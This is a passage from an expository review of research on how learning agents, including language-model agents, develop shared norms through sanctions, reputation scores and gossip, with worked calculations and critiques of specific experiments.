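In the cleaning game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, each apple is worth 1. Cleaned patches become dirty again, so somebody has to keep cleaning. An agent can eat 20 apples in a row before it turns grey, so one that cleaned a patch after every twentieth apple would never look like a free rider. The colours show recent conduct only roughly, and a norm based on them can require only behaviour that they reveal.

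The zapping beam works the same way in both games. It reaches three squares ahead and stops at the first agent it hits. The punisher can't move while firing. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target, equal to the reward for ten apples, and removes it from the game for 25 steps.

The berry game ran 20 times with the Classifier Norm Model and 20 times with plain A3C, each time from a different random starting point. The cleaning game ran 10 times with each. The plain A3C agents could also zap one another, so the comparison measures the effect of the classifier and the pseudoreward, not of allowing punishment.

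### What the groups achieved

Groups with the Classifier Norm Model earned more reward in both games, even after the penalties and lost time. The totals exclude the pseudorewards, so the gain does not include bonuses for zapping. Vinitsky and colleagues present most of these results as curves without exact figures, which makes the size of the gain hard to state.

Agreement also improved. In the cleaning game, the groups came to favour one kind of pollution over the other. In the berry game, the leading colour came to occupy more than half of the field on average, compared with a third at the start. The gain in reward probably came mostly from runs that got much closer to a single crop. If a berry's ripening speed is proportional to its colour's share of the field, a field with half one colour and a quarter each of the other two produces only an eighth more ripe berries than an even mix, whereas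 a single colour produces three times as many as the mix.

Vinitsky and colleagues also plotted each run as a path inside a triangle whose corners stand for all red, all green and all blue. Runs without the classifier tended to stay near the middle, where agents either don't plant or cancel out one another's planting. Runs with the classifier moved towards the corners, and those that reached a corner mostly stayed there. Nearly all of this movement happened in the first 100 million training steps. After that the norms were fairly durable, though one run fell back into complete free riding and a few others drifted slightly.

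A group might behave better simply by punishing more, so the number of zaps matters. In the berry game, the classifier barely changed the number of zaps, so the improvement must have come from a change in who got zapped and for what. In the cleaning game, the number rose, so better-directed punishment and more frequent punishment may both have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The group still earned more overall, so the extra apples added more reward than the extra zaps took away.

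The classifiers quickly learned to predict the group's zaps. Vinitsky and colleagues measured their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of zaps and the share of non-zaps that a classifier gets right, and found that it passed 90%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because, if agents zapped at 1% of opportunities, a classifier that never predicted a zap would be right 99% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

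The classifiers also predicted zaps accurately in runs where their predictions had no effect on the agents, so ordinary learners evidently zap in patterns that can be recognised from a single picture. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the patterns may be as simple as zapping when two agents compete for a berry, or zapping agents of a certain colour. High accuracy therefore shows only that the zaps are predictable; they may not express a useful rule. When the pseudoreward was switched on, accuracy settled faster because the agents changed their behaviour to fit the predictions, which means the classifiers were partly creating the patterns they predicted.

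### How punishment teaches compliance

An agent that plants red must try both colours to learn that planting green gets it zapped less often. It learns to switch only if its colour makes a noticeable difference to how often others zap it. Vinitsky and colleagues measure this difference with two ratios, which they call teaching signals.

Teaching signal 1 corresponds to the free-rider problem. It compares free riders with agents of the leading colour, and a high value gives agents a reason to work. Teaching signal 2 corresponds to the start-up problem. It compares agents of the second most common colour with those of the leading one, and a high value gives them a reason to do the same work as everyone else.

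To compute the signals, one needs the probability of a zap given a colour, which follows from Bayes' rule. The overall frequency of zaps cancels out, leaving

$$\frac{P(\text{zap}\mid\text{grey})}{P(\text{zap}\mid\text{leading})}=\frac{P(\text{grey}\mid\text{zap})\,/\,P(\text{grey})}{P(\text{leading}\mid\text{zap})\,/\,P(\text{leading})}$$

Suppose 60% of the agents are red, 20% are green and 20% are grey. Red agents receive 30% of the zaps, green agents 30% and grey agents 40%. Teaching signal 1 is then (0.40/0.20)/(0.30/0.60) = 4, and teaching signal 2 is (0.30/0.20)/(0.30/0.60) = 3. Red and green agents receive the same number of zaps, but there are three times as many red agents, so each red agent is zapped a third as often as each green agent, on average.

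In the berry game, the classifier clearly raised the first signal early in training, when agents were deciding whether to plant at all. In the cleaning game, the effect was noisier and appeared later. The second signal rose more sharply than the first, so the model seems particularly good at punishing the wrong kind of work, which fits its success in getting groups to agree.

A ratio alone doesn't establish that punishment is strong enough to change behaviour. As the first section explained, the difference between the two probabilities of punishment, multiplied by the penalty, has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. Rates of 40% and 10% give a ratio of 4, and so do rates of 0.4% and 0.1%, but for the same penalty the second pair creates an incentive a hundred times smaller. The rise in earnings is better evidence that the incentive was large enough, while the ratios help to explain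 its direction.

### The bandwagon

At the start of training there is no norm, and agents zap more or less at random or to get at food. By chance, they will zap agents of one colour slightly more than the others. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that the model magnifies such accidents, which they call a "bandwagon" effect.

Suppose that in the early log agents zapped green planters at 1.2% of opportunities and red planters at 1.0%, with 1,000 opportunities for each. The best output of the balanced classifier is then 0.52 for green and 0.48 for red. These outputs are close, but they fall on opposite sides of one half, and the pseudoreward depends only on which side an output falls. Once the classifiers learn this pattern, zapping a green planter earns a pseudoreward of α and zapping a red one brings a penalty of 2α. Agents then zap green planters more and red planters less, so the pattern is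 much clearer in the next stretch of the log. The classifiers become more certain, green planters learn that planting red is safer, and the red share of the field grows. Red berries then also ripen faster, which gives agents another reason to plant them.

All sixteen classifiers learn from a shared log, so they turn the same slight chance imbalance in its cases into the same rule. If each agent learned from a different handful of cases, some would come to punish green and others red.

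Agents can also come to punish free riding as a group without any of them intending to discourage it. If early zaps are mostly attempts to take food, they will tend to hit agents near ripe berries, and agents that eat without planting spend more time there. Those agents are grey, so the classifier learns to treat greyness as something the group punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test this account, and they say that they lack a full explanation of how the model selects norms and keeps them stable.

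### Settling on a berry that nobody prefers

Some groups in the berry game ended up growing blue berries, although half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. The table shows how much an agent would earn from different fields if each colour ripened at a speed proportional to its share of the field and all agents ate equal portions of whatever was ripe. The unit is the reward from an equal portion of an all-blue field.

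| What the field grows | Agent that prefers red | Agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| One third of each colour | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Half red, half green | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 |
| All red | 2 | 1 |
| All green | 1 | 2 |

A blue field is better for everyone than either mixture. But if the group completed a switch from blue to red, half its members would get twice the reward and the rest would get no less than before. The blue norm is therefore better than having none, but plainly worse than other norms the group might have had.

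The bandwagon can lead a group to a norm its members dislike, because the classifier learns from zaps and not from the agents' tastes. If chance has made blue planters the least zapped, it recommends leaving them alone and punishing the others. The norm is then hard to leave, even for agents that dislike it. A single red patch in a field of a hundred ripens at about one ninety-ninth of the speed of the blue ones, so an agent that plants it gets almost no berries from it and risks a zap. Red would become competitive only if enough agents switched at the same time, and the others would punish the first to try.

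Vinitsky and colleagues regard this arbitrariness as a merit in a model of society, since human norms also persist when better ones are available, but it is a warning for engineers. They add that there may be games in which the model would settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms, and that maintaining any norm takes effort that a group could spend on something else. A fleet of cars that learned from human drivers' honks might also pick up the drivers' prejudices.

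### Why the classifier has to stop learning

Vinitsky and colleagues ran three ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to find out what it contributes. They ran each one ten times in the cleaning game, which has fewer agents and runs faster. One ablation restricted classifiers to sanctions that the agents themselves had experienced. Its results fell between those of the full model and those of plain A3C.

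In the main experiments, the classifier stops learning early and stays frozen for the rest of training. The settings list the cut-off as 50 million steps in the cleaning game and 100 million in the berry game, though the main text gives 500 million. In another ablation, Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning, and the group's earnings rose sharply early on, then quickly declined.

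They offer two possible explanations and can't tell which is right. The first is that agents may give up free riding before they give up stray zaps. Most of the remaining zaps would then hit cooperative agents, and the classifier would learn to recommend punishing cooperation. The balanced sample seems likely to make this worse, because the algorithm still looks for 32 punished cases however few offences there are, so stray zaps replace real offences in the sample. In the extreme case, every agent behaves identically, punished and unpunished cases look the same, and the classifier's best output is exactly one half. Any small fluctuation can then push it towards recommending punishment for everyone.

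The other explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose a skill when they stop training on it. Once the norm succeeds and nobody plants green or idles, the log contains no examples of the group punishing such behaviour. The classifier loses the ability to recognise it, so agents stop punishing it and the behaviour returns.

Both explanations concern what recent data contain, and the classifier trains only on fresh batches. With a permanent log, it could also train on old offences. This might prevent forgetting and would at least dilute the accidents, but it could also preserve rules that the group has good reason to give up. Testing this would also help show which explanation is correct.

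Freezing the classifiers weakens the case for a public record, despite the high returns. After the cut-off, new entries in the log no longer change what agents classify as punishable. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that cars could use a database of sanctions to learn the customs of a new city, but cars with frozen classifiers could not do this. Someone also has to choose when to freeze. Vinitsky and colleagues chose the time by running the system without a freeze and noting when balanced accuracy passed 90%. They tried one cut-off in the berry game and two in the cleaning game. Competing companies would have to find a suitable time without such a trial run, and would probably have to agree on it, since agents that froze at different times might preserve different norms.

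### How large the pseudoreward has to be

The remaining ablation reduced the pseudoreward. In the main cleaning experiments, α was 1 and β was 2, so the penalty for a zap that went against the classifier equaled the reward from two apples. Vinitsky and colleagues set both to 0.9. Agents earned slightly less reward as a result, but still more than plain A3C agents.

They point out that the 0.9 penalty is less than the value of an apple. An agent that zaps a cooperative neighbour to get one more apple gains 1 and loses 0.9, so it comes out 0.1 ahead. With β at 2, it would be 1 worse off. The change also stops discouraging random firing, because an agent that is right half the time now breaks even instead of losing α/2. Either effect could account for the small drop in earnings, since the ablation changed both the ratio and the size of the penalty at once.

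The berry game used much smaller values, 0.2 and 0.4, after brief trials with values two and four times as large, all in the same two-to-one ratio. The results suggest that the exact ratio isn't critical, but they cover only a narrow range. None of the three ablations separates the classifier's two functions: it gives the policy a prediction of what the group would punish, and it determines the pseudoreward. An agent that received only the prediction, with no bonus or penalty, might behave quite differently.

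### Attempts to rebuild the model, and its successors

Rebuilding the experiments takes a lot of computing power, since each run occupied 16 graphics processors and 800 ordinary processors for one day in the cleaning game and two in the berry game. The most direct attempt, *Meltingpot initial trials*, is an online project log by an independent programmer who set out to reproduce the model in the public version of the berry game. The programmer replaced A3C with PPO, another standard learning algorithm, and gave the classifier two successive pictures instead of one. The programmer found that this was the only game in the collection at the time that let outside software read the data on zaps, and that agents with a memory did considerably better than agents without one. The log, which is labeled a work in progress, contains runs with the norm classifier but no written results for them, so it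 neither confirms nor contradicts the original findings.

*Altared Environments* indirectly supports one part of them, since its PPO learners with neither a rule nor a bonus for punishing did as poorly as plain A3C. But its successful groups learned from a fixed rule that the environment enforced through rewards, so their success is little evidence that agents can work out a norm from one another's zaps.

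Another way to find norms is to search for them from outside the group. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) gave each group a table that fixes how much an agent in one role rewards or punishes an agent in another. For example, the table might require farmers to reward hunters. Agents learn by trial and error which role earns the most reward, but they do not choose whether to sanction. An evolutionary procedure randomly changes the table, lets the agents learn their roles again, and keeps the new version if the group's average payoff rises by more than a penalty for extra rules.

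The norms that emerged redistributed income from agents in well-paid roles to agents in necessary but badly paid ones. These groups earned more than groups of purely selfish or purely altruistic learners. Such a search inherently favors norms that benefit the group, whereas the bandwagon does not. In a blue field, the search would adopt a red norm if a random change produced one and the group then earned more. But this method requires someone outside the group, or competition between groups, to compare whole systems of rules by their results. Vinitsky and colleagues wanted a method that works without access to everyone's rewards.

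Later theoretical work keeps the idea that agents learn from sanctions against others, but drops the picture classifier. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats sanctions mainly as signals to everybody who hears of them, and they need not affect the target. A person who tells friends that the president has behaved appallingly does the president no harm, but changes what the friends think is acceptable in a president. A log of zaps would omit that remark because the remark punishes nobody.

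In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, sanctions are pieces of language that change an agent's behaviour by entering its memory. No separate network has to be trained for millions of steps, and learning never has to freeze. Norms could also cover conduct that leaves no visible trace, such as breaking a promise, because language can report what a picture of two coloured figures in a field can't show. Vinitsky and colleagues had suggested a smaller step in the same direction, in which the classifier would receive a short video of what happened before each zap.

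Theorists have also begun to study why groups settle on one norm and not another. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) cites Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments as part of a recent empirical tradition that has developed separately from game theory. It tries to connect the two by treating norms as correlated equilibria, as in the traffic light example in the previous section, and studying how populations evolve towards them.

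## Reputation: public scores, private opinions and gossip

An agent can use a reputation to find out whether another agent it has just met usually cooperates, which it can't learn from the norm classifier. For reputations to work, learners need to judge conduct the same way and respond the same way to the resulting labels. If half of them take the label "1" to mean "help this agent" and the other half the opposite, the labels are useless.

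### Labels from a central observer

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) had a central observer, rather than the learners, judge behaviour. Ten Q-learners met in random pairs, and each could give up 1 unit of reward to give its partner a benefit b. The observer then labelled both agents by the Stern Judging rule, under which an agent is good if it helped a good partner or refused to help a bad one, and bad otherwise.

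This rule can sustain cooperation once agents have adopted it. Suppose b is 5 and everyone helps only good partners. An agent that refuses a good partner saves 1 immediately but loses 5 at its next encounter. Models in which agents copy their more successful peers predict about 70% cooperation in a group of this size. The Q-learners, however, cooperated hardly more than under a rule that labelled everyone bad. Even when b was 10, cooperation reached only about 40%.

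However, universal defection is also an equilibrium, because a good label brings no benefit if nobody acts on it. Suppose a share x of an agent's partners help only good agents and the rest help nobody. A good label then brings an average benefit of 5x at the next encounter, and earning it means giving up 1, so it is worthwhile only if x is above 0.2. Early in training, agents act erratically and few of them respond to labels, so defection looks better and they settle on it.

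Anastassacos and colleagues replaced some of the learners with fixed agents that helped good partners and refused bad ones. Cooperation rose suddenly when these agents made up 20% of the population, which fits the calculation. The fixed agents also established which label meant "good". An "introspective" reward, based on what an agent would earn against a copy of itself, encouraged cooperation but did not establish a shared meaning for the labels. Some agents helped partners labelled 1 while others helped those labelled 0, and cooperation stopped at about 75%. Combining this reward with only 5% fixed agents raised cooperation to at least 90%.

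The learners had much more difficulty when they also had to judge. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent labelled the pair and received no reward for judging well. Without help, the learners all defected. When half the population consisted of fixed agents, the learners cooperated with one another only 30% of the time, and adding the introspective reward raised this to 80%. They mostly came to judge by the simplest rule, which treats helping as always good and refusing as always bad.

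Anastassacos and colleagues describe this result as a stable equilibrium, but the theorem of Clark and colleagues gives reason to doubt it. Refusing to help raises an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, and in such a game a record of only an agent's own acts is not enough to keep cooperation stable. The fixed agents and the extra reward were probably sustaining it.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) gives a full account of which norms are stable when reputations are public and agents sometimes make mistakes. In the 2021 experiment, however, the learners didn't learn to cooperate even though Stern Judging was a stable norm. Since then, work on learning agents has mostly tried to help them learn to cooperate or to do without the central observer.

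### Being recognised

A group may not need a central observer if its members can see who does what. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, tested this with 120 people and 120 trained agents. Groups of five played the original version of Clean Up, which has only one kind of pollution. In some rounds players could tell one another apart, and in others they looked largely alike.

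The simulated agents received a pseudoreward for keeping up with the group. If c is the amount of pollution that an agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group average, the pseudoreward is

$$r_i=-\alpha\max(\bar c-c,\,0)-\beta\max(c-\bar c,\,0)$$

with α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20. At the middle of these ranges, an agent that cleans 4 units less than average loses 10.8, and one that cleans 4 units more loses 0.72. Agents therefore dislike being exploited, but they dislike looking lazy about fifteen times as much.

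Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. Both also took turns cleaning the river rather than dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more consistently earned more. The pseudoreward has no term for turn-taking, so reproducing this human behaviour is a success for the model.

The model is less informative about why reputations work. Its agents lose reward for a poor record even if nobody treats them any worse, so the experiment shows what happens when agents care about their standing, but not how they might come to care. The human results don't depend on this assumption, but they have more than one possible explanation. Names make it easier to admire a hard worker, but also to punish a repeat offender, since players could give up 4 points to take 40 from someone else.

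In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), largely the same team returned to Clean Up with a new learning model. The model reproduced the difference between identifiable and anonymous groups, and both people and agents again took turns.

### Why private opinions drift apart

When agents judge each other for themselves instead of sharing a central observer's labels, they sometimes disagree, and this can be enough to destroy cooperation. Earlier theory had identified eight norms, the "leading eight", that sustain cooperation when reputations are public, including Stern Judging. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, gave each agent its own opinions and let it occasionally misperceive what others did. Most of the eight were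 no longer stable. Even where one of them evolved, cooperation could drop considerably when errors were common.

*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that disagreements multiply because opinions about one agent affect how observers judge the next. If Q refuses to help R, an observer who thinks R is a cheat approves of Q, while one who thinks R is honest disapproves. Their disagreement about R has led them to disagree about Q, although both saw the same act and applied the same rule.

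A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose everyone watches every act and uses Stern Judging, but gets each judgement wrong with probability ε. Let a be the probability that two observers agree about a random agent. Apart from mistakes, they agree about Q exactly when they already agreed about R, so after one more round of judgements

$$a_{\text{new}}-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)^2\left(a_{\text{old}}-\tfrac12\right)$$

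If 2% of judgements are wrong, agreement falls from 100% to 72% after ten rounds and 54% after thirty. It eventually settles at 50%, the level expected by chance. Agreement can fail even sooner if agents miss many encounters. *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* (2012) notes that private opinions tend to become uncorrelated when too few agents observe each encounter.

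Cooperation needs more agreement than this. Let helping cost c and be worth b to the recipient, and ignore mistakes in the latest judgement. An agent that helps only those it considers good looks good to observers who share its view of the recipient, which happens with probability a. An agent that never helps looks good only to observers who think badly of the recipient, which happens with probability 1 − a. The conscientious agent therefore receives help more often by 2a − 1, but spends ca on helping others. It comes out ahead only if

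$$b(2a-1)>ca,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a>\frac{b}{2b-c}$$

Agreement must be above 56% if help is worth five times what the helper gives up, and above 67% if it is worth twice as much. If agreement is only 50%, no benefit is large enough.

Gossip can bring opinions back together, and Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) model how it does so in *A Mechanistic Model of Gossip, Reputations, and Cooperation*. A calculation simpler than theirs gives an idea of how much is needed. Suppose that after each round every agent has a probability q of adopting the opinion of a single shared source, and otherwise keeps its own. Two agents who both consult the source are sure to agree. Agreement then settles at

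$$a=\frac12+\frac{q^2/2}{1-(1-q^2)(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

With the same 2% error rate, agreement settles at 56% if agents consult the source a tenth of the time, 73% if they consult it a quarter of the time and 90% if they consult it half the time. About 10% gossip would therefore be enough when help is worth five times what the helper gives up, and about 20% when it is worth twice as much. A shared source can produce agreement even when it is wrong, so a group that agrees about everyone can still be wrong about some of them.

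A group could also choose a rule that doesn't spread disagreements. If helping is always good and refusing is always bad, observers can judge Q without having an opinion about R. But then an agent that refuses to help a cheat gets a bad reputation, which is the problem that Stern Judging solves.

### Learning to rate the neighbours

In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) let agents learn how to rate one another. They placed 400 agents on a square grid with wrap-around edges, where each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), gives every agent two neural networks. The dilemma policy chooses whether to cooperate, using the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbours. The evaluation policy then rates each neighbour between 0 and 1. An agent's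 reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives.

A good reputation increases an agent's reward directly:

$$r=[\beta+(1-\beta)P]\,r^{\text{env}}$$

Here r^env is what the agent earned from the games, and β sets how selfish it is. If β is 0.6, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps all of its earnings and one with the worst possible reputation keeps 60%.

Ratings affect neighbours only after they have learned from them. LR2 therefore updates the dilemma policies first, lets the agents play again and then adjusts each evaluation policy according to how the rater's earnings have changed. The rater compares its earnings from each neighbour with its average across all neighbours. The printed formula adds up these differences, which always gives zero, so the training presumably uses each one separately. A penalty also discourages agents from rating a neighbour very differently than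 others do.

The update depends on how the neighbours' policies respond to the ratings, so LR2 is less decentralised than it may appear. Competing companies would be unlikely to let one another see their cars' policies.

Agents learned to tell defectors from cooperators. Defectors' reputations stayed below 0.1, while cooperators' averaged about 0.75 even where cooperation was failing. The next table compares the rewards for the two actions using these figures, with β at 0.6 and a defector's reputation rounded to 0. Mutual cooperation yields 1, mutual defection yields 0 and an exploited cooperator gets −0.33. The temptation T is the reward for exploiting a cooperator.

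| Cooperating neighbours | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting, T = 1.30 | Reward for defecting, T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.29 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.34 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.64 |

At the lower temptation, T = 1.30, an agent does better by cooperating if at least three of its neighbours cooperate. At T = 1.37 it needs all four, so agents at the edge of a cooperative cluster do better by defecting. Consistent with this, cooperation in the simulations first declined until only clusters of cooperators remained, and these then expanded when T was low enough. The final level of cooperation was 82% for T = 1.30 and 15% for T = 1.37. With β at 0.5 both figures were above 90%, and with β at 0.7 they were 15% and zero.

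Agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions, without reputations, almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents with reputations that didn't affect their reward cooperated 95% of the time in a mild dilemma but never in a harsher one. In the harsher dilemma, agents using LR2, which does change the reward, cooperated 98% of the time. The change to the reward evidently accounts for most of the cooperation when the temptation to defect is strong.

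It is less clear that learning to judge increases cooperation much. Ren and colleagues also tried four fixed rules for assigning reputations. Stern Judging produced no cooperation at all. The simplest rule, helping good agents and refusing bad ones, gave 80% cooperation at a temptation of T = 1.30 and 11% at T = 1.37, almost the same as LR2. A more lenient rule, which approves of anyone who helps and also of those who refuse bad agents, gave 52% and 37%, worse than LR2 at the lower temptation but better at the higher one. LR2's main advantage is therefore that nobody has to choose the rule in advance.

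The method is also fragile. When agents had eight neighbours, cooperation fell to 1% or less. When 10% of the agents cared only about their earnings from the games, cooperation at T = 1.30 dropped from 82% to 35%, and when 30% did, it disappeared. These agents were ordinary selfish learners, the kind that reputation was meant to make cooperate, and they didn't lie or collude.

### Learning from gossip and from encounters

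Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out a further problem with LR2's reward. Reputation multiplies losses as well as earnings, so a cooperator exploited by four defectors loses 0.79 if its reputation is 0 and 1.32 if its reputation is 1. Their method, COOPER, does not change the reward, and agents learn to use reputations only because doing so helps them earn more in the game.

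Each COOPER agent i has an opinion ξ of every other agent, a number from −1 to 1 that starts at 0 and has no fixed meaning. It shares these opinions with its neighbours in a social network. At each step it also plays a game with a random partner j, who need not be a neighbour. Two small neural networks update its opinions:

$$\bar\xi_i=\psi_i(\xi_i,\,\xi_{N_i}),\qquad \xi_{i\to j}^{\text{new}}=\phi_i(\bar\xi_{i\to j},\,H_{ij})$$

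The gossip rule ψ combines the agent's opinions of everyone with those of its neighbours, N_i. The policy then uses the combined opinions to choose an action. After the game, the encounter rule φ revises the agent's opinion of its partner using their last two encounters, H_ij. Because the rules are separate, an agent can treat gossip differently from its own experience.

The whole chain is differentiable, so when an action earns more than expected, training can adjust the policy and both rules together. During training, the policy receives the opinion formed after the encounter, although during play it had to act on the earlier one. Song and colleagues do this so that opinions better predict what partners will do. An optional term pulls an agent's opinions towards its neighbours' average. The researchers used this term when the learner joined agents with an existing norm, but switched it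 off when every agent was learning from scratch.

A single COOPER agent coped well with established norms. In one test, it joined agents programmed to defect unless their opinion of their partner was high enough, with a threshold of 0.5. Each act of cooperation raised that opinion by 0.25, so without gossip the newcomer had to cooperate with the same agent three times before getting anything back. It learned to do so, and its partners then began to cooperate. This raised its opinion of them, and its gossip led them to cooperate with one another too. In a mixed population, it cooperated less with unconditional helpers, apparently because it had learned that it could exploit them a little without ruining its reputation.

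When ten COOPER agents learned together in a network with a few well-connected hubs, cooperation reached 73%. In the game they played, helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.3 and raised the recipient's by 0.5. Agents without a reputation module learned to defect. Cooperation dropped noticeably without the gossip rule. It never emerged without the encounter rule; gossip can only spread information that some agent has already obtained.

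Where every agent was connected to every other, an odd norm emerged in which agents tended to alternate between cooperating and defecting with each partner. Song and colleagues describe this norm with simple rules. An agent cooperates if its opinion of its partner is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6. Cooperating lowers that opinion by 1 and defecting raises it by 1. Two such agents both cooperate, then both defect, and so on, each earning 0.2 in every other round.

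Under these rules, an agent can gain by always defecting, although Song and colleagues say that no agent can gain by departing from this pattern. An agent's opinion of its partner depends on what the agent itself did, not on what the partner did, so it keeps cooperating in every other round whatever the partner does. A partner that always defects earns 0.5 in those rounds instead of 0.2. Song and colleagues' example covers only a single defection, after which the offender follows the rules again. Their simplified rules may leave out something that the real networks do. Still, opinions that work this way track whose turn it is to give rather than the partner's character, so high cooperation among COOPER agents is only weak evidence that they have learned to shun cheats.

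Larger groups cooperated less after the same amount of training, with cooperation falling from 73% among ten agents to 40% among thirty and 34% among sixty. Song and colleagues suspect that this is because gossip needs more steps to cross a larger network. But larger groups may also need more training, so experiments that vary how far opinions travel while keeping the group the same size are a better test.

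### Gossip in words

Unlike COOPER agents, which have to learn what a number means, language-model agents can use words such as "selfish" whose meaning they have already learned. This removes much of the difficulty that made the Q-learners fail. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies self-interested language-model agents that take turns as donor and recipient. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor. In the paper's system, ALIGN, the recipient sends the whole community a message about what the donor did, in one of five tones that express different degrees of approval or disapproval. Donors read the log of past messages before deciding whether to help. The log resembles a public sanction record, except that its entries are opinions.

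Cooperation can be an equilibrium here if the agents care enough about the future. Donating costs c now, and a donor in good standing receives b in the next round, which counts for γb if each round's delay reduces a reward's value by a factor γ. An agent in good standing repeats this exchange every two rounds, so its total payoff is

$$-c+\gamma b-\gamma^2c+\gamma^3b-\dots=\frac{\gamma b-c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

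An agent that defects and never receives help again gets 0. Donating is therefore worthwhile if γ ≥ c/b, provided that recipients report honestly and donors act on the reports. The game must also have no known last round, because a donor in that round would gain nothing by donating, which would remove the incentive to donate in each earlier round too.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025. Without gossip, six never donated, and the most generous, GPT-4o Mini, donated 36% of the time. With gossip, donation rates ranged from 60% to 100%. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 went from never donating to always donating. Models built for reasoning also tended to stop donating when the game had a fixed end or when future rewards counted for little, so they were responding to incentives, not just being agreeable. Some chat models kept donating even when it didn't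 benefit them.

The design is limited because each agent made only four donation decisions, despite being told the game was endless, and each condition ran only five times. Results for some models varied widely between runs. But the effect of gossip was large, and similar gains appeared in an investment game and a simulated market. Agents also gave less and less to a newcomer that always defected as reports about it accumulated.

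Cooperation depended on the words in the messages as well as on how widely they spread. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a public 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents which number meant good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. This is again the problem of the meaningless label, which language seems to largely solve.

Gossip matters much less when agents can learn from experience and choose their partners. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind LR2) describes a system called RepuNet. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini write a short description of each agent they meet, score that agent from −1 to 1 and decide whether to stay in contact. They can also gossip after an encounter. The table gives the share of cooperative choices at the end of each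 of three games.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving scheme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip led to a drop of two to four percentage points, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off the defectors, and they could apparently tell from their own experience whom to avoid. Their gossip also gave little warning, since about 90% of it in the energy-saving game was positive. In ALIGN, by contrast, agents never meet the same partner again, so gossip is their only source of information about a new one.

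Reputation may not be the best way to get agents to cooperate, even when they are language models. *CoopEval* compared it with repeated play, mediators that agents can ask to decide for them, and contracts that make payments depend on what each agent does. Contracts and mediators were the most effective for capable models. Both require an institution that agents trust to carry out its decisions, whereas gossip needs only a way to send messages and listeners who take them seriously.

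## Private, local and population-wide sharing compared

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a sanction record needs to be public, an ablation in the cleaning game. They trained each agent's norm classifier only on sanctions that agent had observed, rather than on the whole group's log, and kept the pseudoreward. Averaged over ten runs, these agents earned more than plain A3C agents but less than agents with the full log.

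The published curves don't show the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the gap is. Vinitsky and colleagues also describe the private data both as sanctions an agent observed and as sanctions it experienced. It is therefore unclear whether an agent learned anything from zaps it saw between two others.

They suggest that the private classifiers did worse because they had far fewer cases to learn from, which may have made the norm noisier and harder to learn. This is plausible because the average agent takes part in only 200 of the 1,600 sanctioning opportunities that sixteen agents can produce in 100 steps. If the group zaps at 2% of opportunities, the public log contains 32 zaps, just enough to fill the classifier's training sample, but the average agent takes part in only four of them. The cleaning game has fewer agents, so the difference would be smaller there.

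Private cases also differ from one agent to the next. Suppose the log of a sixteen-agent group contains 16 zaps at green agents and 8 at red ones, out of equal numbers of opportunities. Anyone who reads it can see that the group punishes green more. If each agent instead has a one-in-eight chance of knowing about each zap, about 61% of agents will have seen more zaps at green, 22% will have seen equal numbers, and 17% will have seen more at red and would start punishing the wrong colour. Giving every agent the same small extract from the log would test whether private learning suffers more from this disagreement or from a shortage of data. If the group still did well, the main problem would be disagreement, and if it did badly, it would be the shortage of data.

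### How opinions spread in *Gossip Agents*

The ablation has no middle condition in which agents share what they know with their neighbours. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) compares private, local and population-wide sharing in a single system, although its agents share opinions of one another instead of sanctions. The agents are independent deep Q-networks, and the broadcast radius ρ sets how far they share their opinions.

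At each step, agent i gives every other agent j a mark σ, which is +1 if i saw j behave well, −1 if it saw j behave badly, and 0 if it saw neither. Fixed rules define good and bad conduct, so the agents do not have to learn them. A mark of 0 leaves i's opinion of j unchanged. Any other mark moves the old opinion o towards the mark, giving a raw opinion ω:

$$\omega_{ij}=\alpha\,o_{ij}^{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_{ij}$$

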